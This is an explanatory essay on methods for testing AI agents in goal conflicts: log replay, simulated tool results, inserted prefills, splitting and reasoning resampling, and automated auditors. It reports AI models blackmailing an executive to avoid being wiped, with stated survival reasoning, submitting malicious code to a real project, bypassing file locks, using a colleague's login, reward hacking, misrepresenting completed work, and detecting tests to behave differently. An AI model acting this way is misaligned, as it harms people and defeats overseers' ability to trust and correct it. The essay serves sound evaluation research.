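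### Why chat may be an easy case

In chat, a person writes every other message. If the model misunderstands a question, the person can repeat it, which brings the conversation back to roughly where it would have been. An agent that works alone for hundreds of steps gets no such help, so two agents' histories could diverge much more.

Each simulation also lasts only one reply, so a new model that would gradually lead people into unfamiliar situations over ten turns can't do so. The prefix error reflects such drift, because GPT-5.4's own histories would contain it, but only to the extent that the drift changes how often the next reply falls into one of the 20 categories. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

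The two models were also closely related, and many of their rates were similar. The typical rate varied more over the weeks that people used a single model than it did from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

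Much older histories provide a harder test. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models continue about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The results gave a rough guide to misbehaviour in recent use, with 95% of the forecasts within about 11-fold of the real rate. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate to the real one, although the models that wrote the histories predated the behaviour by years.

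Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely connected with work by agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, as for the other categories. The age of the histories may be one reason. Another may be that WildChat contains few long tasks, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. The earlier model can't have distorted the history in a conversation with only one user message, because it contributed nothing to that history.

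This kind of testing can also miss rare events. OpenAI puts the lowest rate its experiments can measure at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

An examiner interested in goals could instead search the same logs for a planned conflict and have the new model continue each example many times. If the conflict occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a million conversations should contain about 100 examples. As with any other log, the resulting choice rate would cover only situations that the old model reached. A 2.5-fold error would also matter more here than in a forecast of rare misbehaviour. If replay gave a choice rate of 30%, the true rate could be 12% or 75%.

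### Inventing the results of an agent's commands

An agent may run hundreds of commands before it returns to the user, and each result affects what it does next. If an unreleased model ran those commands on live systems, the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict. Rebuilding every outside system as it was on the day of the recording is often impossible.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model, the *tool simulator*, make up the results. They used about 120,000 runs from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which GPT-5.4 had worked for OpenAI's own employees. GPT-5.5 then took over for the final turn. The tool simulator had four sources to draw on:

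- the original run, so that a repeated command could get the same result as before, including a failed connection
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run some commands for real
- a database of commands and results from other runs
- access to network services that allowed reading but no changes.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared history and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the additional sources and 49.5% of the time with all four. Guessing would give about 50%. The researchers had improved the judge over eight rounds, so it wasn't especially easy to fool. They also had GPT-5.4 continue its own histories with simulated tools, and it misbehaved at rates close to the real ones.

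A convincing result can still be wrong. If the simulator invents a plausible error message for a command that would have succeeded, the judge may not flag it, but the agent will then try to fix a problem that doesn't exist. GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, and a different model might detect flaws that it missed.

Williams and colleagues note that the original run helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path. This is the most important caveat for testing goals. Suppose the old agent asked permission before deleting a backup and the new one deletes it immediately. The recording contains no result for the deletion, so the simulator has to determine whether it succeeds, fails or sets off an alarm, and what the agent does next will depend on that result. The deletion itself is still good evidence, because the agent chose it after seeing a real history. The agent's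 later actions are weaker evidence, and they get weaker the further it moves from the recorded run.

### Writing a conflict into the history

If no log contains the conflict, the examiner has to write a history that does. Suppose an agent's instructions are to cut storage costs and never to delete customer records. The examiner could write a history in which the agent has tried every other way to cut costs and found that old customer records take up most of the space, then let the tested model choose the next step. Every model gets the same history, and the examiner can change one sentence at a time to see which details affect the choice. Text that an examiner places in the model's own past turns or partial answer is called a *prefill*. Some safety tests use prefills in which the model has already begun to misbehave, to find out whether it will continue.

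In Witty and colleagues' terms, such a history is usually off-policy for the tested model and may be close to unreachable. A game-playing agent in that position might stand still, while a language model might infer that someone else wrote the words attributed to it, conclude that it is being tested, and behave better than it otherwise would.

A model's ability to recognise inserted histories could change a test result substantially. Suppose a model deletes the records in 40% of cases when it reaches the situation through its own actions, but never when it recognises that the history was inserted. If it recognises 35% of inserted histories, the examiner will see deletions in 0.65 × 40% = 26% of tests. If it recognises 95%, that figure falls to 2%.

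Replay has a version of the same problem, because an older model wrote the replies that are presented as the new model's own. Williams and colleagues tested whether replayed conversations look artificial. GPT-5.2, acting as a detector, classed 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of each set of traditional tests. But GPT-5.2 had also written both the histories and the new replies in that comparison, so the result can't show whether a model notices that a different model wrote its earlier replies.

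### Which games does the model prefer?

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested directly whether models can recognise inserted text. A model that objects to a past turn in which it plotted to seize power may have recognised that it didn't write the turn, or it may object to the plot itself. To avoid this ambiguity, the researchers used harmless questions with two possible answers, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbuster games.

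They wrote 1,527 of these questions, each in seven wordings, and kept only those to which the tested model gave the same answer every time. Then they inserted text that argued for one of the two options, most importantly the one the model didn't prefer. They did this in three ways:

- They put a piece of reasoning before the answer and cut it off in mid-sentence.
- They wrote roughly the first 25 words of the answer itself.
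- They invented a complete earlier reply, followed by a user message asking for a final choice.

Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance. *Detection* means that the model, when asked afterwards, answers that some of its earlier text was not its own. *Resistance* means that its final answer moves away from the option that the inserted text supported. For example, a model that had always chosen indie games might read praise of blockbusters inserted as its own text, change its mind halfway through and pick indie games after all. This counts as resistance whether or not the model suspects that the text was inserted.

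Eight models had enough stable preferences to test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where the text was, and never flagged an unaltered conversation. When the inserted text was reasoning, it detected 35% of the insertions and resisted 49%. It both detected and resisted the text in about 24% of these cases, detected it but went along with it in 11%, resisted without detecting it in 25%, and did neither in 40%.

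The pattern depended on where the text was inserted. When it was the start of an answer, Opus 4.5 detected it but continued anyway in 28% of cases, and resisted without detecting it in 12%. When it was an invented earlier reply, those figures were 4% and 28%. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08, so an examiner can't infer one from the other.

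Detection and resistance also seem to have different causes. When another model rewrote the inserted reasoning in its own style, Claude models detected it much more often but resisted it about as often as before. Resistance depended mainly on content. For every model, the odds of resisting were at least 6.5 times as high when the text opposed the model's preference as when it agreed.

A model's resistance to inserted text can be useful to an examiner studying its goals. A model that returns to indie games after a paragraph praising blockbusters has a preference strong enough to survive contrary text. Detection is more worrying, because a model that recognizes the text as inserted could be responding to the examiner instead of to the conflict.

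The 9% to 35% range is also a cautious estimate, because Opus 4.5 had to answer the question about its past without reasoning first. Under Wang and colleagues' strongest prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. Warning models that text might not be theirs also raised detection, but it produced more false alarms.

### Disowning a past that looks bad

Wang and colleagues then tried the kind of history that safety tests use, in which the assistant has already taken seriously harmful actions. After Claude Opus 4.5 continued the run, they asked it whether it had written the earlier messages. It said it had not in 88% of cases.

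This figure has no control for false positives. A control would require runs in which Opus 4.5 really had behaved that badly by itself, and such runs are hard to obtain. Without one, a model that disowned every shameful message, including its own, would score just as well. Results from ordinary software tasks make this plausible. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the runs it saw, including most of its own successful ones. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim a run as theirs if it had succeeded, so they seem to have been judging quality as well as authorship.

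Models also picked up on accidental clues. When the testing software reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2, it added formatting tags that the model received but that an examiner reading the displayed conversation would not see. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for thinking the messages weren't its own, and removing them changed its answers substantially. Opus 4.5 was the best of the tested models at identifying its own software runs but did little better than chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Neither seems to have a general ability to recognise its own work.

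In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues took existing conversations and replaced one of the assistant's turns with text from another source. Fourteen models judged whether the turn had been replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one replaced turn and one original turn, it would rate the replaced one as more likely to have been tampered with about 80% of the time. The conversations came from public collections published in 2022 and 2023, so success may depend more on noticing a sudden change of style than on recognising one's own writing.

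When the same models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned that anything was wrong. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so unprompted. In one example, the assistant boasted about identity theft in the inserted turn, and Opus 4.5 replied that it would not say such things.

How reassuring this is depends on why the models said nothing about authorship. If a model doesn't consider who wrote the text unless asked, detection rates from direct questions greatly overstate the distortion in an ordinary test, and the hypothetical fall from 40% to 26% wouldn't happen. But a model could detect that it didn't write the text and not mention it. Even when asked, Opus 4.5 quite often returned to its usual preference without flagging the text, so behaviour can change without any statement to explain it. These experiments covered only what the models wrote, so they can't show which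 explanation is right.

An examiner can check the raw data for stray formatting. Whoever writes the insertion can also imitate samples of the tested model's own answers, which made detection less frequent in Wang and colleagues' tests. The examiner should also ask the detection question about unaltered runs of the same kind. If the tested model will produce a suitable turn by itself after enough attempts, the examiner can select that turn and avoid foreign text altogether.

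### What outside examiners can still change

Developers have begun to restrict these methods, mostly for reasons unrelated to testing. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended writing the start of Claude's answer to get a particular format or keep a character consistent. Anthropic now rejects such requests for Claude 4.6 and later models, where the conversation must end with a user's message. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Release notes* warned that prefilling can also return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's smallest current model.

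This prevents outsiders from repeating two of the three preference tests on newer Claude models. One test writes the start of the model's answer. The other inserts reasoning, which Wang and colleagues also put at the start of the visible answer for models that don't accept inserted reasoning. The third test still works because it invents a complete earlier reply, which is followed by a user message. Their published results for Claude go up to Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since released Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, so the detection rates may be quite different now.

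A second restriction protects the model's saved reasoning. When Claude reasons before a reply, the developer's program receives an encrypted copy and sends it back with the next request so that Claude can build on it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that people had been editing earlier parts of conversations to make Claude reveal this reasoning, which they could use to train rival models. Anthropic's software now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before each piece of reasoning are the same as when Claude produced it. If they aren't, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to remove the affected reasoning instead.

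The check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

Suppose an examiner has a real run of 50 turns and wants to change one instruction in turn 3. With these models, the examiner has to remove the reasoning from every later turn. The context then contains the model's actions from those turns but not the reasoning behind them, as it did in the original run. If the model makes a different choice in the changed run, the cause could be the missing reasoning rather than the new instruction. To separate the two, the examiner can remove the same reasoning from a copy of the run that keeps the original instruction, and compare the results.

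Adding to the end of a run causes no such loss. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* documentation, a turn from another company's model can follow Claude's own turns, as text and tool calls, and Claude's earlier reasoning remains valid. An examiner could let Claude work normally until just before the conflict, then add a single such turn to create it. Nearly all the history would then be genuine. However, the added turn would have no saved reasoning, and Claude might notice that.

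Open-weight models have none of these restrictions, because the examiner runs them and controls everything they receive.

### Asking about an act and watching for it

An examiner who has a history can ask the model whether the next step would be acceptable instead of running the simulation. Asking takes far less work, but the answer can be a poor predictor of what the model will do.

The clearest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. During one of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the moment just before the model submitted the code. They started from a summary of the run, like those agents routinely use when a long task fills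 their context. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

Mythos 5 started from the same summaries and either carried on with its task, with simulated tool results, or was asked about the maintainer and the limits of its task. When asked, with about four additions, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it carried on with the task, the additions did not change how often it attacked, and it attacked in every run even with all 16.

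Of the six other models, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to be trustworthy.

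One possible explanation is that training the model to behave well carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't test this without details of the training. The examiner wants to know what the model does when nobody has asked, but the question is also part of the context, so a model that has just read it is in a different state from one that has just read the output of its last command.

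## Reaching the conflict through the agent's own actions

An examiner can change the agent's surroundings so that the agent reaches the conflict by itself. The agent then produces the history itself, so the examiner doesn't need to insert foreign text or ask extra questions. The examiner can also save promising runs partway and continue them many times, or use a second model to steer the situation during the run.

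### Layouts with no way around the conflict

In the two-door level, the examiner can remove the corridor and make both doors open into the room. The junction, the exit sign and the locks stay the same. The agent then enters the room whether it follows the sign or picks the unmarked door, so the reach rate is 1.

This helps with the agent that remembers whether the sign was lit, because it now enters the room on the runs that used to end in the corridor. But it enters after following a lit sign, whereas in the original level it could have got there only by ignoring one. Because it followed the sign, it may still expect an exit and head for the first one it sees. The new result therefore applies directly only to the new level, and the examiner has to argue that it also holds for the original.

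The examiner could instead put the room at the start, before the agent has made mistakes or used up time. This makes agents of different skill easier to compare, but the examiner then doesn't learn what the agent would choose after 300 steps of work. If every training level began at a junction, a level that begins in the room may also be as unfamiliar to the agent as a state produced by a reset.

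Coding tasks allow similar layouts. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes the tests in existing programming problems so that they contradict the description. For example, if a function should return 4, a test may require 5. Whatever route an agent takes, it has to choose between following the description and passing the tests if it keeps working on the task.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, show how much the layout matters. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had three models continue each one, while another model played the user and the computer for up to three exchanges. Claude had produced the sessions up to the cut, so the tested models wrote only what came after it. There were three situations:

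- The agent must edit a particular file, and the computer refuses because the file is read-only.
- The user only asks questions, such as why some code is slow, and never requests a change.
- The agent's own login fails, and a colleague's working login sits in a nearby file.

The models got around the lock, or tried to, in 87% to 94% of runs. The reach rate must have been at least that high, since an agent can't work around a lock it hasn't encountered. They used the colleague's login in only 1% to 6% of runs, but Lim and Neo found that in some runs the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the login. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 6% therefore depends on both its reach rate and its choice rate. GPT-5.6 Terra also scored 6% when the user only asked questions, but that score is close to a pure choice rate because every message in that situation gives the agent a chance to edit files without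 permission.

However, a forced encounter isn't necessarily a conflict between goals, because an agent might take the read-only error for a broken setting that the user would want fixed. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test on the same 100 sessions with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. The judge no longer flagged any runs by GPT-5.6 Terra or DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it still flagged 13 by Kimi K3. In one run, Kimi K3 acknowledged the rule and then reasoned that it needed to work around the restriction. In another, it tried to unlock the file, then reread the rule and left the file alone. The results for the other two models are strong evidence that the rule mattered, though 100 runs without a violation can't rule out a violation rate of up to about 3%.

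### Continuing the runs that get closest

Sometimes the examiner can't change the layout, perhaps because the question is about an existing product. *Multilevel splitting* then produces more arrivals by spending most of the computing time on runs that are already on their way. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the method to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. A simple version has five steps:

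1. The examiner chooses a series of checkpoints that every route to the conflict must pass. The last checkpoint is the conflict itself.
2. The agent makes $N$ runs from the normal start. Whenever a run reaches the first checkpoint, the software saves the complete state and stops the run.
3. The software starts $N$ new runs, each from one of the saved states picked at random, and saves the state of every run that reaches the next checkpoint.
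4. It repeats this until some runs arrive at the conflict.
5. The examiner multiplies the shares of runs that succeeded at each stage.

With $K$ stages and a success probability of $p_k$ at stage $k$, the reach rate is

$$\rho = p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_K.$$

Suppose there are three stages, each with a success probability of 0.1, and 100 runs per stage. About 10 of the first 100 runs reach the first checkpoint. The next 100 runs start from those 10 states, and about 10 runs reach the second checkpoint. The last 100 start from there, and about 10 reach the conflict. The reach rate is $0.1^3 = 0.001$, so 10 arrivals would take about 10,000 ordinary full runs instead of 300 partial ones.

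This closely resembles Højmark and colleagues' version of the milestone method, but an examiner interested in goals cares more about the runs that reach the conflict than about the success rate, because each of those runs shows the agent making a choice after taking every earlier step itself.

Ten arrivals from splitting give less information about ρ than ten from separate runs, because several may share most of their history. In the worst case, all ten descend from a single run that passed the first checkpoint. Even if every saved state at a stage is equally likely to lead to the conflict, the estimate of ρ has a relative standard error of about 54%, the same as from roughly 3,400 ordinary runs. Splitting still greatly reduces the work needed, but by a factor closer to eleven than to the thirty one would infer from the number of arrivals. The examiner should report how many separate first-stage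 runs the arrivals come from.

Continuing each arrival many times doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the agent always takes the coin after half the possible histories and always takes the exit after the other half. With ten independent arrivals, the standard error of the choice rate is about 16 percentage points, whether the examiner continues each arrival once or a thousand times.

As with other resets, a saved state has to be complete. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which uses splitting to study network failures, stores all the simulator state needed for a restart. Each continuation also needs fresh random numbers. If neither the agent nor its environment behaves randomly, every copy of a run will end the same way, so splitting doesn't help.

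### Splitting on simulated roads

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, tested a simulated car that has to change lanes on a busy motorway. The runs differ because the car's perception has random errors, which imitate those of a neural network that detects obstacles. They scored how close each run had come to breaking a traffic rule, rather than choosing checkpoints in advance. They started with 250 runs, and in each round they replaced the 25 safest with copies of riskier runs, restarted from the moment those runs crossed the current danger threshold.

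| Traffic rule | Rate in 100,000 ordinary runs | Estimate from splitting | Estimate from 250 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 0.88% | 1.2% |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0% |
| Don't hold up traffic | 0.36% | 0.47% | 0% |
| Don't drive faster than traffic to the left | 0.0048% | 0.035% | 0% |

The estimates are averages over five repetitions. Splitting did well on the first three rules, but its estimate for the last was about seven times too high. The reference figure for that rule comes from only about five violations, so it is rough too, but probably not enough to explain the difference. Innes and Ramamoorthy also found that some discard rates led to "extinctions", where all the runs had the same score, so there was no riskier run to copy.

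The last column makes splitting look somewhat better than it is. When each round discards a tenth of the runs, it takes about 50 rounds to reach a rate of 0.4%, or some 1,300 restarts on top of the original 250 runs. That many ordinary runs would also have produced a few violations of the third rule, although they would have taken longer than the restarts. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that reusing earlier runs complicates the comparison.

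Examiners can also apply splitting to the conditions of a drive, without interrupting the drive itself. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, searched simulated traffic conditions for ones in which OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, came close to an accident. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations standard methods need. In theory, the relative variance of such an estimate grows with the logarithm of 1/ρ, where ρ is the event's probability, while that of ordinary sampling grows with 1/ρ. If the probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the relative variance doubles with splitting and rises a thousandfold with ordinary sampling.

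A related method, *adaptive stress testing*, searches for the most likely way a system can fail. It could show an examiner a plausible path to a conflict, but not how often the agent takes that path or what it usually chooses when it reaches the conflict.

### Measuring progress in text

Splitting works only if the examiner can tell which unfinished runs are getting closer to the conflict. This is easy when a car is approaching another car, but much harder when a language model is in a conversation that may or may not lead to a decision about deleting a backup.

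Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. The ideal score for an unfinished text is the probability that the event will eventually happen if the model continues from there. Calculating it requires summing over every possible continuation, and the small model GPT-2 can write about $10^{47}$ sequences of just ten tokens. Before the model has written anything, this score is the probability of the event, which is what the examiner set out to estimate. A second model could learn to predict the score from examples, but ordinary runs would contain hardly any examples of a rare event.

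Yang and colleagues get around this by changing the model's weights so that it produces the event more often, then reweighting the results to match the original model. In the setting where their results were easiest to check, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. The models were small, with at most about 2.6 billion parameters. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses staged sampling with language models, but its stages are increasingly severe responses to different prompts, not points along one agent's run.

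An agent's task often has more obvious stages than free text does. If the agent must open the storage folder, list the largest files and identify old customer records before it can consider deleting them, each of those actions can serve as a checkpoint, provided the agent can't reach the records any other way.

Splitting shows only what the agent chooses on runs that reach the conflict. Even with better checkpoints or more splitting, it can't show what the agent would choose on the other 99.9% of runs in the example. An examiner may not need to know that to estimate how often the agent will choose the coin in normal use, but does need to know it if they worry that a future version or a different user will reach the conflict more often.

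### Resampling a model's reasoning

Branching is particularly easy with a model that reasons in text before it acts. The examiner can cut off the model's reasoning after any sentence and let the model continue from there many times. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with four open-weight reasoning models in a fictional scenario. The model manages email for a company that plans to wipe the model at five o'clock, and it discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. For each model, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail, then generated 100 continuations per sentence.

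The researchers used the same method to test whether a change of mind would prevent the blackmail. They inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Some were foreign, meaning the researchers had written them by hand or taken them from another model or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the rest, they had the model write many possible next sentences and picked ones with the intended meaning. They call these sentences *on-policy* because the model could plausibly have written them at that point.

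In the blackmail scenario, 11% of the resampled sentences had no effect on the text immediately after them, compared with 25% to 28% of the foreign ones. Resampled sentences changed the model's plan only slightly more often, in 67% of cases compared with 62% to 65%. Most of the gap in sentences with no effect came from cases where the model acknowledged the new sentence but kept its plan, which happened after 21% of resampled sentences and about 10% of foreign ones. In a similar whistleblowing scenario, the difference in changes of plan was larger, with 87% of resampled sentences changing the plan compared with 70% to 79% of foreign ones.

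These figures cover only the next 128 characters, and the two kinds of sentence differed more in their effect on the final decision. Foreign sentences barely changed how often the models went on to blackmail, while resampled ones changed it substantially and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. An examiner who wrote "But I'm not sure" into a model's reasoning and saw no change might wrongly conclude that doubt has no influence on the model. Part of the difference may come from content, though, because a sentence the model writes for a particular moment may raise a more specific doubt than one borrowed from elsewhere.

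Resampling can also test whether a model's stated goal drives its choice. The models often wrote sentences about their own survival. A model may repeat a deleted idea two sentences later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the reasoning altogether. Statements about survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, sooner than any other kind of sentence, and their absence made almost no difference to the final decision. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect. This is evidence against assuming that the stated motive drove the choice, but the researchers examined only text, and a model could have a motive that doesn't depend on the sentence expressing it.

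It can be hard to tell where in its reasoning a model makes the choice. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, then moved the opening part of its reasoning to a copy of the question without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. If choices between goals also develop gradually, a branch that starts just before the final decision may come too late to show much variation.

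The method takes a lot of computation. If each piece of reasoning has 100 sentences, sampling 100 continuations per sentence for 20 pieces takes 200,000 continuations for one model. The method also works only if the model produces the required sentence. If a particular doubt comes up in 1% of samples, 100 attempts have only a 63% chance of finding it. And because all the original reasoning had ended in blackmail, the experiments don't show how the models would have responded to the same sentences in runs that ended without blackmail.

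### Examiners that respond to the agent

A layout or a set of checkpoints can fail if the agent does something nobody planned for. An adaptive examiner watches the run and adjusts. In the two-door level, it might wait for the agent to choose the corridor and then have the corridor lead to the room.

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, does this for language models. A person writes a short *seed instruction* describing what to explore. An auditor model then writes the user's messages, invents tools and makes up their results. A judge model scores the finished transcript. If the tested model never opens the folder containing a colleague's login, the auditor can have the user mention the folder. According to Anthropic, the auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model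 since Sonnet 4.5.

The drawback is that different agents no longer take the same test. Wang and colleagues, who used Petri conversations to study prefill awareness, note that the tested model's early replies affect what the auditor writes next. Any difference between two models' results therefore reflects the whole exchange, including the auditor's messages.

The choice of auditor can matter more than the choice of agent. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri on coding agents and scored them from 1 to 10 for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible tasks. Grok 4.5 averaged 1.70 when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor and 4.78 when another copy of Grok 4.5 was. DeepSeek V4 Flash also rose from 1.68 to 3.85 with the same change of auditor, so the effect isn't only due to a model auditing itself.

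The auditor's background material had an even larger effect. With Grok 4.5 as both auditor and tested model, the average fell to 1.32 when the auditor could consult a real codebase and rose to 9.07 when it had records of the model's earlier attempts at a similar benchmark. A summary of that benchmark, without the records, produced most of the increase. Background material can also change which model looks worse. When GPT-5.6 Sol tested for sycophancy without the codebase, DeepSeek scored 5.70 and Grok 3.35. With the codebase, DeepSeek scored 4.10 and Grok 5.00, though chance could explain the order of these two scores. Slater and colleagues suggest piloting an audit with several auditors.

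These scores don't show whether a weaker auditor failed to bring about the conflict or the agent behaved better once the conflict arose. There is also a trade-off between keeping the conversation realistic and getting the agent to the conflict. Lim and Neo told their auditor to observe more than press, which probably helped keep the conversations natural but also seems to be why some agents never came across the colleague's login.

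Researchers have made the tests more alike in several ways. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compares models only on audits that began from the same seed instruction, although the conversations can still differ. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) forbids rollbacks, so each audit has a single branch. Rollbacks can change the results considerably. If an agent misbehaves on 20% of attempts, an auditor that can go back and try five times will see it misbehave at least once in 67% of audits.

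*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) turns the audits back into a fixed test set. It audited four trained models, took the 50 prompts that had drawn the most concerning behaviour from each, and ran every model on the combined pool. Because the prompts were chosen for their effect on those four models, the pool may miss the weaknesses of other models. The models also no longer reach the prompts through their own conversations.

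An examiner who wants to keep the conversations adaptive needs to log how each one went. The log should include the share of each agent's audits that reached the conflict. For each audit that did, it should also include the turn on which the agent met the conflict, how hard the auditor had pushed, how many branches the auditor had tried, and what the agent could still do. Suppose one agent meets the conflict after a single neutral request, while another meets it only after the user has pleaded three times. If both then delete the records half the time, their equal scores don't mean that they respond alike to the same situation. The examiner can compare the agents on audits that reached the conflict in similar ways, or run new audits until there are enough of those.
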